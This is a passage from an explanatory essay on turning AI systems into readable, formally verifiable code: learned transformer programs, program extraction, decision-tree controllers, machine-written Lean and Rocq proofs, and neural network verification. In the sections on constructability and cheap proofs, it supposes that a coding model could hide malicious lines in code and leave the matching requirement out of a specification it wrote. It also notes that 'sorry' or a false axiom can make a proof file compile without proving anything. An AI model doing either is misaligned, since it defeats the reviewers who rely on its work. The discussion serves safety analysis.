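flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", the indices are 0, 1, 2, and `length - indices - 1` gives 2, 1, 0. So the first position selects position 2 and copies "y", the middle position copies "e", and the last copies "h".

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Learning requires turning trained weights into programs, but an ordinary trained network has no obvious translation into RASP.

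### Training a network that converts exactly

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts the network so that it can always be translated into a program. The residual stream holds separate named variables, so there is no superposition. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned rule pairs each possible query with exactly one key, and the head copies the value from the nearest position with that key. Other heads count matches, and each layer of neurons acts as a lookup table.

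Gradient descent works by small steps, but a choice such as which variable to read has no intermediate values. Training therefore starts with a probability for each option and gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Software then takes the most probable option for every choice and writes the result as a Python program that computes exactly what the final, discrete network computes.

In one small task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For `a1b2b2a`, the answer is 1. The learned program has two attention heads, and amounts to this:

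```
previous = token one position to the left
answer   = nearest token whose "previous" is the current letter
```

The token 1 has an "a" to its left, so the final "a" finds and copies it. The real Python lists each case separately (position 3 looks at position 2, position 4 looks at position 3, and so on) instead of using a general rule of "one position to the left".

Longer programs are less like anything a person would write. One program of about 300 lines sorts short sequences correctly more than 99% of the time. For positions near the start of the output, one of its heads looks for a 1, and for later positions it looks for a 4. The head then raises the score of that digit at those positions.

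Friedman and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy on five of seven such tasks, with inputs of at most 16 symbols. As inputs and vocabularies grew, the programs' accuracy fell behind that of ordinary transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. The team could write perfect programs in the same form by hand for many tasks, so they attributed the shortfall mostly to the training method.

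### What the accuracy figures hid

These scores count each output symbol separately, so a sum with one wrong digit still gets credit for the other digits. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks and also measured how often the whole answer was correct. They then changed the training, mainly by adding examples of the kinds that had caused errors, and searched the resulting models for remaining mistakes. The table shows their best models for five tasks.

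| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes | Error found after changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% | None, up to 7 symbols |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | None, up to 6 symbols |
| Matching two kinds of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% | Yes |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Adding one- or two-digit numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | Yes |

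The improved ranking score overstates how well the extracted program performs, because it was measured on the network before its choices became discrete. Making the choices discrete can sharply reduce accuracy. At one point in training, an addition network that could still blend several options got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

With code, an error that testing missed can be found and explained, as the counting task shows. The original program had a perfect score on its test sample, but a solver (software that searches for inputs that break a rule) found that it failed on seven 4s in a row. The code showed that the program counted all seven correctly but then chose its answer from a list that stopped at six, because no training example had needed a seven. Only six of the 279,936 possible seven-symbol inputs repeat one symbol throughout,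 so a random sample could easily miss them.

A second model with the same layout got 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs wrong, and each of the 42 contained a symbol that appeared six or seven times. Lee and colleagues added examples with high counts and retrained five models from different random seeds. All five answered every possible input correctly. Within that small domain, checking every input gives a stronger guarantee than any bound from testing a sample.

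Reading the ranking program helped less. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should list the symbols from most to least frequent as 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. For the second place, one part of the program correctly counted four 4s. The rest of the program slightly favoured the right answer, scoring 3 at 15.89 and 4 at 15.80. The count then took 8.58 off the score for 3 but only 1.45 off the score for 4, so the program chose 4. The retrained program answered 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count had badly chosen weights. Lee and colleagues could explain these mistakes, but they did not work out the full method of either program, each of which has more than 2,000 lines.

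### Extracting a program afterwards

Another approach is to train a network without these restrictions and then look for a program in it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with recurrent networks, which process one item at a time and keep their memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number. Next it groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. This turns the network into a table that gives the next label and output for each label and input. MIPS then searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

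For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which two bits are enough to label. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. If *c* and *d* are the next digits of the two numbers, the program repeats two lines:

```
output = carry xor c xor d
carry  = 1 if carry + c + d > 1 else 0
```

The program computes both from the old carry. This is the addition method children learn at school, but in binary. The network learned it from examples alone, and Michaud and colleagues used the verifier Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. A Transformer Program could not be nearly as neat, because transformers have no loops. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for adding *n*-digit numbers needs *n* + 2 layers to pass the carries along.

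Whole numbers are harder to recognise because the network stretches and shifts them. Suppose one part of the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so these are the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and increased by 0.2. With the simplifying step, the program for adding the last five inputs stored those numbers and added them, whereas without it the program started from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixed its variables at every step.

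MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples and three attempts, solved 30. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had already learned perfectly, and language models have improved so much since January 2024 that the comparison is now weak evidence of what they can do. One of the tasks MIPS failed was finding the most frequent number. It couldn't extract a program because the network kept track of that number with continuous quantities that didn't form clusters.

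Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small, ordinary transformers. They first rewrote the whole network in a version of RASP, with separate variables for each path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear step can replace the network's rescaling of its activations. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the rewritten program had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning cut it to three lines, which measure how often each character occurs, use these frequencies as scores and output the character with the highest score.

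The method worked only on some networks. The team trained models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the best models still worked on the longer inputs, and the team could extract a short program from them. On three others, no model worked on the longer inputs, and extraction failed. In a second set of tasks, about which symbols may follow one another, extraction succeeded for nine of the 14 models that worked on longer inputs and for none of the three that failed on them. A failed extraction may therefore be a useful warning that a network relies on many special cases, but it is unreliable because extraction also failed for five models that worked on longer inputs.

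Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that does. As an explanation of the network, such a program could be wrong about up to one input in ten, and pruning may have discarded parts that cancel each other out. These faults matter much less if engineers run the program instead of the network, because they can test its three lines directly and don't need to know how the network did the job.

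### Copying a controller into a decision tree

The program that replaces a robot's network could be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. One question might be "is the nearest person less than three metres away?" *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) built such trees by copying neural controllers.

The simplest way to copy a neural network controller is to record what it does and fit a decision tree to the records. But the tree will make small mistakes, which lead it into situations the records don't cover. Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, therefore lets the tree act, looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds those answers to the records and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times.

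VIPER also gives each situation *s* a weight of

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from there, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what it can expect if it first takes action *a*. The weight is the cost of the worst possible move. A warehouse robot in an empty aisle has little to lose by turning the wrong way, so that situation counts for little, while the last metre before a person counts for a lot. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and actions) that played perfectly. An older method without the weights needed 7,967.

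Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a tree would never lose a simplified Pong, in which one paddle keeps a ball bouncing off walls. The tree had 31 nodes and had not missed in 50 test games. A solver searched for a starting position that would lead to a miss and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and the ball could get past. The researchers found the part of the tree responsible and added one question at the top so that the paddle would make a safer move near the edge. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed never falls below a set minimum.

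The proof required exact equations for the ball's motion. The researchers had no such equations for the original Atari game, so for that game they could prove only that small changes to the input would not change the tree's move in five chosen situations. The tree also received the ball's position and speed as numbers, so it did not have to find the ball in an image.

Larger trees are harder for people to follow. A tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned 96% of the network's reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the questions that led to a deep tree's decision, but people can't work through such a tree. Some of the size is unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not make the best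 trade-off between size and performance.

### Code written by a language model

A language model can write readable names and comments, which helps with Juliano's labelling problem. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) uses one to write code that replaces some of a system's language model calls. It records the inputs and outputs of one step, such as picking out the date on an invoice, and has a strong coding model write several Python functions to do that step. It runs each function on the recorded examples, then gives the best function's failures to the coding model for another round of writing. A function may return no answer, in which case the system calls the language model as before. The system can't recover if a function returns a wrong answer, so the method keeps a function only if wrong answers are rare on examples held back for testing.

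*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes writing whole AI systems this way. Each improvement would be a pull request, a proposed change to the code that reviewers read and test before accepting. A pull request shows exactly which lines changed and why, whereas backpropagation can alter every weight at once. The paper's main evidence is Stockfish, a chess engine that used no deep learning until 2020. Between its first and tenth versions, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that lead, the tenth version would be expected to score about 99% against the first.

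Stockfish shows that a readable program can become superhuman without getting larger. But its designers knew the exact rules of chess, and it relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Segerie and Gédéon accept Sutton's bitter lesson but argue that it favours computation and search, not neural networks in particular. They also admit that nobody knows whether code could match a network at Go or language, and they call this question a crux.

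They tested the idea on recognising daisies in photographs by training separate tiny networks to detect petals, flower centres, leaves and stems, then combining the results. The system was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a single network of about the same size. Its parts were interchangeable, though. Replacing the petal detector with one trained from a different random seed caused no noticeable loss, which engineers can't expect when they swap parts between ordinary networks. The parts were still neural networks, and people had to sort the training images by hand because language models did it too unreliably.

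Language models could also write world models as code. For the warehouse robot, a language model might write a function that takes the robot's speed, load and braking force and returns its position a tenth of a second later. Engineers could check the function against recorded runs, read its formula for stopping distance, and use it in a proof, as Bastani and colleagues used their equations for Pong. If no recorded run took place on a wet floor, the check won't reveal that the function leaves out the effect of wet floors. But because the function is code, an engineer who reads the formula may notice that nothing in it depends on the floor.

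Existing methods can learn very small world models of this kind. Three of the programs MIPS extracted compute motion under Newton's laws, for an object moving freely, under gravity and on a spring. Modeling a whole warehouse or kitchen would be much harder. Segerie and Gédéon thought a complete simulation in plain code would be too hard to write, and planned to test their systems in a simulation that was a neural network.

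### What won't fit into code

Seeing and using language are the hardest abilities to put into code, and even researchers who write programs for transformers doubt it can be done. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be turned into a simple program, though it may contain simple programs for particular jobs.

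Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable for safety-critical systems to take positions and speeds as input instead of pixels, since most proofs need a world model in those terms anyway. The system still has to get the positions from its camera, and recent work on readable controllers often uses a neural network for that. A proof about the decision tree would then cover only the people the network detects.

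Juliano proposed separating data from code. A program that recognises faces might have a readable algorithm and a huge table of measurements, which analysts could study with statistics and charts. He warned against using the table to make the code look simpler than it is. The danger is that an engineer could understand every line of the algorithm and still not know whether a robot will stop for someone in a grey coat, because the table determines whether the robot recognises them as a person.

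A program that calls a neural network is opaque wherever it leaves a decision to the network. A speed cap written in ordinary code holds whatever the network outputs, but stopping for people still depends on the network. Splitting the work among several narrow networks helps engineers test and replace each one, as with the petal detector. The functions that replace calls to a language model are less reassuring because they can pass difficult cases back to the opaque model.

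### Code that nobody can read

Learned programs can also be too long to understand. Lee and colleagues' programs took more than 2,000 lines to rank up to seven symbols, and ranked them badly. Juliano replied that people understand the parts of the world's open-source software they work on, even though nobody understands all of it, so a bigger program needs a bigger team. Segerie and Gédéon calculated that someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines each, that is 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS.

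Both replies assume that the program divides into parts that make sense separately. In the ranking programs, each count was correct and easy to understand, but the mistakes came from the weights that combined it with everything else. More readers would not have helped much with those mistakes. A language model told to write clear code may well do better than gradient descent here, since it has learned from programs that people wrote for one another.

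A reader of *Constructability* raised a worse possibility, that the model writing the code might hide something in it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, often through what seems to be an honest mistake. Reviewers would therefore have to find every bug to rule out malice. The reader suggested banning the hardest kinds of code to check, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory does in its programming rules. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the coding model and have its work audited, but they assume for now that deep deception can be neglected. This is a large assumption, because the coding model would be the kind of opaque network they hope to replace.

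Software can check a program that nobody has read, but the work grows quickly as its inputs get longer. On one of Lee and colleagues' harder counting tasks, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of up to six symbols and had not finished checking seven-symbol inputs after eight hours. The team ran the program on every seven-symbol input instead. With six possible symbols, each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by six, so there are more than two billion inputs of length 12. Michaud and colleagues' proof about binary addition avoids this problem because it is based on the two lines that the program repeats and doesn't require listing the numbers the program might add.

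## Machine-written proofs about ordinary code

Dafny, the verifier that Michaud and colleagues used for binary addition, passes a program and its specification to an automatic solver, normally Z3. This works well for two lines of code, but larger programs are harder. Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started the Lean project in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people guide. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether a written proof proves a written statement. Rocq, formerly named Coq, is another.

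### A statement, a proof and a checker

A speed cap for the warehouse robot takes one line of Lean, and proving something about it takes two more:

```
def cap (v : Int) : Int := min v 5

theorem cap_safe (v : Int) : cap v ≤ 5 :=
  Int.min_le_right v 5
```

The first line is the program. It takes the speed that the network outputs, in whole kilometres per hour, and returns that speed or 5, whichever is smaller. The second line is the statement to prove, that `cap v` is at most 5 for every whole number `v`. The last line is the proof, which uses a theorem from Lean's library that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the second.

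A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof. It replaces `cap v` with its definition, `min v 5`, puts `v` and 5 into the library theorem, and compares the result with the statement. The two match, so the kernel accepts the proof. A proof that used `Int.min_le_left` instead would show that `cap v` is at most `v`, and the kernel would reject it. Longer proofs have many such steps, and the kernel checks them all by the same fixed rules.

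The result of this check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. An engineer can therefore let an untrusted language model write a million-line proof without reading it. She has to read only the program's definition and the statement being proved. Such a proof is a certificate, meaning a proof or proved bound that a separate, simple program can check.

The model could still produce a file that compiles without proving the theorem. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so engineers have to search the finished file for both. A bug in the kernel could also let an invalid proof through. Lean's developers guard against this with independent kernels, since one may reject an invalid proof that another accepts.

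### No crash on any input

Proof assistants have existed for decades, but few companies used them on ordinary software because the proofs took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

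The team began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google runs them on open-source software through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Every fuzz test implies a simple specification, that no input should crash the program. The team turned 239 of these tests into formal statements about programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each statement requires the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

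The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. A proof can cover them with invariants, which are facts that stay true however long a program runs. Suppose a loop copies a file, one byte at a time, into a space of 100 bytes, and a counter gives the position of the next byte, starting from 0. If every pass either keeps the counter below 100 or ends the loop, the loop can never write outside the space, whatever the file contains.

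These arguments become very long at the level of single machine instructions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. That report and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) both put the total at about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), by the programmer Alperen Keles, mentions a billion. At 600,000 lines each, 239 programs would need about 143 million lines, so 180 million is much more plausible than a billion.

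Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, made the program write past the end of its reserved memory on certain inputs, a kind of fault that attackers often exploit. Where Claude had to fix the code first, the proof covers the fixed version, not the one people had already installed. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try.

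The theorems apply to a simplified model of a computer. Each program runs in a single thread on a mathematical model of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries included in one file. OpenNET lists faults that this model excludes, such as those caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. Most servers and laptops also use processors other than RISC-V, for which a compiler produces different instructions. Other teams have begun to cover the more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

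Proving that a library never crashes is also a modest result, since a library that always returned the wrong answer could pass. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, and proved that it follows the published standard. Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about Signal's unmodified machine code. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works, so a reviewer has one line to read for every 250 lines of proof. Pushmeet Kohli, who in 2019 wanted proofs of this strength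 about neural networks, is a co-author of the paper.

### Writing code together with its proof

Anthropic and DeepMind started from programs that already existed. A model can also write a new program and its proof together from an English description. The CLEVER benchmark tests this with 161 short programming exercises. For each, a model must write a formal specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must then write the program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems completed all four steps on one of the 161 exercises.

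Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, retried the benchmark with agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Under the benchmark's own rules, the best agent completed 59 exercises. Faults in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. The audit found errors in the reference specifications for 80 exercises, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The agents completed between 75.2% and 96.2% of the exercises for which the supplied material was sound. The comparison with the original systems isn't exact, because those worked under a ten-minute limit, but agents can clearly handle most proofs about programs of this size. All three models are already several releases old.

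It helps to write a program with its proof in mind. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a machine-written formal model can be correct but very hard to prove anything about. For example, a sorting program that works through a list from the front may be easy to reason about in a proof assistant, while one that starts from the back may be hard. An author at zkSecurity has agents write RISC-V instructions and Lean proofs side by side, without any other programming language. He read about the approach about ten years ago in a 2013 paper, but writing the proofs by hand seemed like too much work.

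*ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that all coding benchmarks should ask for proofs, because models now pass most of the tests. It also suggests having a model try to prove that a program breaks its specification. A successful proof gives a concrete input on which the program fails.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem about the speed cap is true, and the kernel was right to accept it, but the theorem doesn't limit speed in reverse. Suppose the network outputs −20, meaning 20 kilometres per hour in reverse. The smaller of −20 and 5 is −20, so the robot backs down the aisle at four times walking pace without violating the theorem. The author also needed a lower limit of −5. The same kind of gap in the specification let the Roomba drive backward.

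A specification can also be plainly wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, advertises as formally verified. The specification for one step of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers, contained the wrong rounding constant. Code that matched this specification would compute the wrong numbers. Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen at the time, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

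If a specification's precondition is impossible to meet, such as a speed both above 10 and below 5, every program satisfies the specification because there is no input on which a program could fail. CLEVER's equivalence test has a related flaw. When the model's specification and the reference both require something impossible, no program meets either, so the test counts them as equivalent and the model gets credit.

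Even a good specification covers only the parts of a system it is applied to. *who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library with Lean proofs that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. The module that reads zip archive headers had no theorems, and it reserved however much memory a header specified without checking the amount. A more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs. The runtime could write outside its reserved memory, and the proofs had assumed it was correct. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a similar case, SP1 Hypercube, a system that lets outsiders confirm that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but reviewers later found gaps beyond the limitations already known.

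A proof about compiled code doesn't have to assume that the compiler translated the program correctly. Keles considers this real progress, because compilers have many bugs and one model of a processor can be used for every programming language. He still calls the part that must be trusted huge, because it includes descriptions of both the processor and Linux.

Keles mainly objects to the phrase "formally verified software", which he would replace with "formally verifying X properties of Y" so that people have to name the properties. When only a few experts could verify software, their reputations and years of peer review gave others some reason to believe that the properties weren't trivial, though even their systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which is far more than those experts can review. He credits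 Anthropic and DeepMind with stating what their proofs assume.

He also argues that testing is easier to trust, because a person can read and reproduce a bug report, while a mistake in any trusted definition can invalidate a whole proof. This comparison is a little unfair, because a bug report shows that a program is wrong, and proof attempts produce plenty of bug reports too. To show that a program is right, a tester can offer only a long list of passed tests, which also depends on someone having known the right answers. His criticism of the phrase is much stronger.

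Some properties are missing from specifications because nobody thought to write them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. Automatic tools seldom detect these bugs because they rarely cause a crash. For example, an online shop might charge a customer twice, and a proof that the program never crashes would not catch this. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. This approach can suggest rules for a specification, though somebody still has to confirm that the software should follow each one. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that better programming languages can help much here, because whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside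 the program.

Keles compares software to a car. An engineer can say exactly what an engine or a database should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat or a good user interface.

### Checking specifications that a machine wrote

Language models now write specifications as well as proofs, and the kernel can't check whether those specifications are any good. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They think the hard part of verification is now choosing the specification and the model of the system.

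CLEVER checks a specification by comparing it with one that a person wrote. Sosso and colleagues found that half of these human specifications were faulty. For the 80 exercises with sound ones, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 77, but the check passed only 61 of those. Most of the other 16 gave a different but reasonable reading of the English. The agents themselves judged which specifications were acceptable, though the researchers inspected their judgements. The team then asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 exercises. It wrote 290 specifications, which matched the reference on only 11 exercises.

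Random testing has the opposite problem of missing bad specifications. An earlier study tested CLEVER's reference specifications on generated inputs and outputs and flagged 18 as defective, mostly because they allowed wrong answers. The audit found 80, so testing missed at least 62. The agents did better because they tried to write proofs using each specification, and a faulty specification tends to make some proof impossible. They could then explain the obstacle or give a counterexample, and people checked their findings.

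Engineers can check a formal model of existing software by comparing it with the software itself. Anthropic's project built a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language's behaviour. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and all the disagreements turned out to be known edge cases.

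*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applied the same idea to CPython. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its functions into Lean line by line, and software compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any proving began. A second agent, which had not written the copy, then had to approve the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project has covered about 16% of CPython. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 matching results would show that a copy differs from the original on fewer than about one input in 10,000, for inputs of the kind tested, but the tests can still miss rare differences. They also show only that the copy behaves like CPython, including its bugs. The proofs exposed many of those bugs and led to 418 reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

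None of these checks comes near the reliability of the kernel. DeepMind kept people involved at this point. An agent drafts specifications under human guidance, and the provers can't change what people have approved. This division of labour makes sense when 26,000 trusted lines support millions of lines of proof, although 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

### What becomes cheap to prove

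For anything engineers can turn into code, proof is no longer the step that takes the most work. The warehouse company could have an agent verify the speed cap, the controller for the light curtain and the rules that connect them. Proof also helps with programs extracted from networks, because a proof with invariants can cover inputs of every length, which Lee and colleagues' solver could not do. But proof can't correct a wrong program, and their ranking programs were wrong.

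Proofs also partly answer the worry about *Constructability*, that a model writing an AI system as code might hide something in it. A reviewer no longer has to find every memory error by eye, because a deliberate error would block the proof just as an accidental one would. But if the model added a line that makes the robot ignore one particular badge, the program would still never crash, so only a specification about badges would expose the line. If the same model also wrote the specification, it could leave out the requirement about badges.

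Machine-written proofs help much less with neural networks. The program that runs a network is ordinary code, loops that multiply and add, and an agent could probably prove that it never crashes or reads the wrong memory. But the same theorem would hold if every weight were replaced with a random number. Whether the robot stops for the visitor in the grey coat depends on the weights, and a theorem about that would still need a formal definition of "person". Some useful properties are easy to state, such as a limit on the network's speed command before any cap is applied, but a prover would have few convenient invariants to use. Programmers deliberately keep a counter below 100, and a proof can use that fact, but training isn't designed to produce such invariants.

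## Proving properties of a trained network

A trained network's arithmetic limits what it can output. A network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the region. For a warehouse robot, the region might be every image that differs from one photograph of a worker by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. The property might be that the robot's speed command stays below walking pace.

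One input that violates a property is enough to disprove it, so most verifiers start by searching for such a counterexample. If they don't find one, they still have to prove that none exists.

### Carrying ranges through a network

Most of these networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The simplest way to bound the output is to replace every number in the calculation with an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value. The true output cannot fall outside the final interval, and the calculation takes only about twice as long as running the network. But the interval may be much too wide.

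Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(*x*) and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives each neuron the interval [0, 1], so it bounds the difference between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, which is [−1, 1]. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons depend on the same *x*.

Linear bounds keep that fact by using formulas in *x* instead of fixed numbers. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is *x*, so *x* is both the upper and lower bound for each neuron. The difference is *x* − *x*, which is 0.

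Linear bounds are less exact when *x* can change sign. If *x* runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(*x*) bends at 0, so no straight line fits it exactly. The line (*x* + 1)/2 lies above it, and *sx* lies below it for any slope *s* from 0 to 1. The difference between the neurons is then at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *sx*. With *s* = ½ this bound is ½ for every *x*, but with *s* = 0 or *s* = 1 it can reach 1. The best linear bounds therefore give [−½, ½], half as wide as the interval result but still not 0. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN adjust these slopes by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as they can, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

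Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining error. If *x* is at least 0, both neurons equal *x*, and if *x* is negative, both equal 0, so the difference is 0 in each case. Verifiers repeat this in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds for a case, drop the case if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split it again. At worst, every ReLU whose input can change sign doubles the number of cases, so 50 such ReLUs give about 10¹⁵ cases.

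### How hard the problem is

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network break a given property, when linear inequalities describe both the region and the property. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a counterexample. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

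Turning logic puzzles into networks shows the difficulty. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the goal is to make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The network takes an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For that clause, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For each variable, it also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is the distance from *x* to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The output is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the distances. With *m* clauses, the output can reach *m* only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A verifier that proves the output always stays below *m* has therefore proved that the puzzle has no solution.

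The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. It was still open when Lance Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026). Even if these problems have no fast algorithms, they might have ones that take less than exponential time. To argue that exponential time is necessary, researchers often cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps when there are *n* variables. Translations like the one above would carry that lower bound over to networks.

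The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

So the usual argument that verification needs exponential time no longer works. Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can still have true consequences, so the conclusion may hold. The saving is also too small to matter at realistic sizes. If the constant left out of the exponent were 1, a puzzle with a million variables would still take about 2^(0.97*n*) steps. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL, a method that practical solvers use to learn from failed cases. The network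 verifier NeuralSAT is built on CDCL.

The new algorithm also doesn't help with every problem in NP. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Network verification probably has the same difficulty, because a translation would need variables for the digits in the arithmetic on every weight, and a network usually has far more weights than neurons.

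NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks that anybody could construct. A developer who wants a proof can try to train an easier one.

### Training a network to be provable

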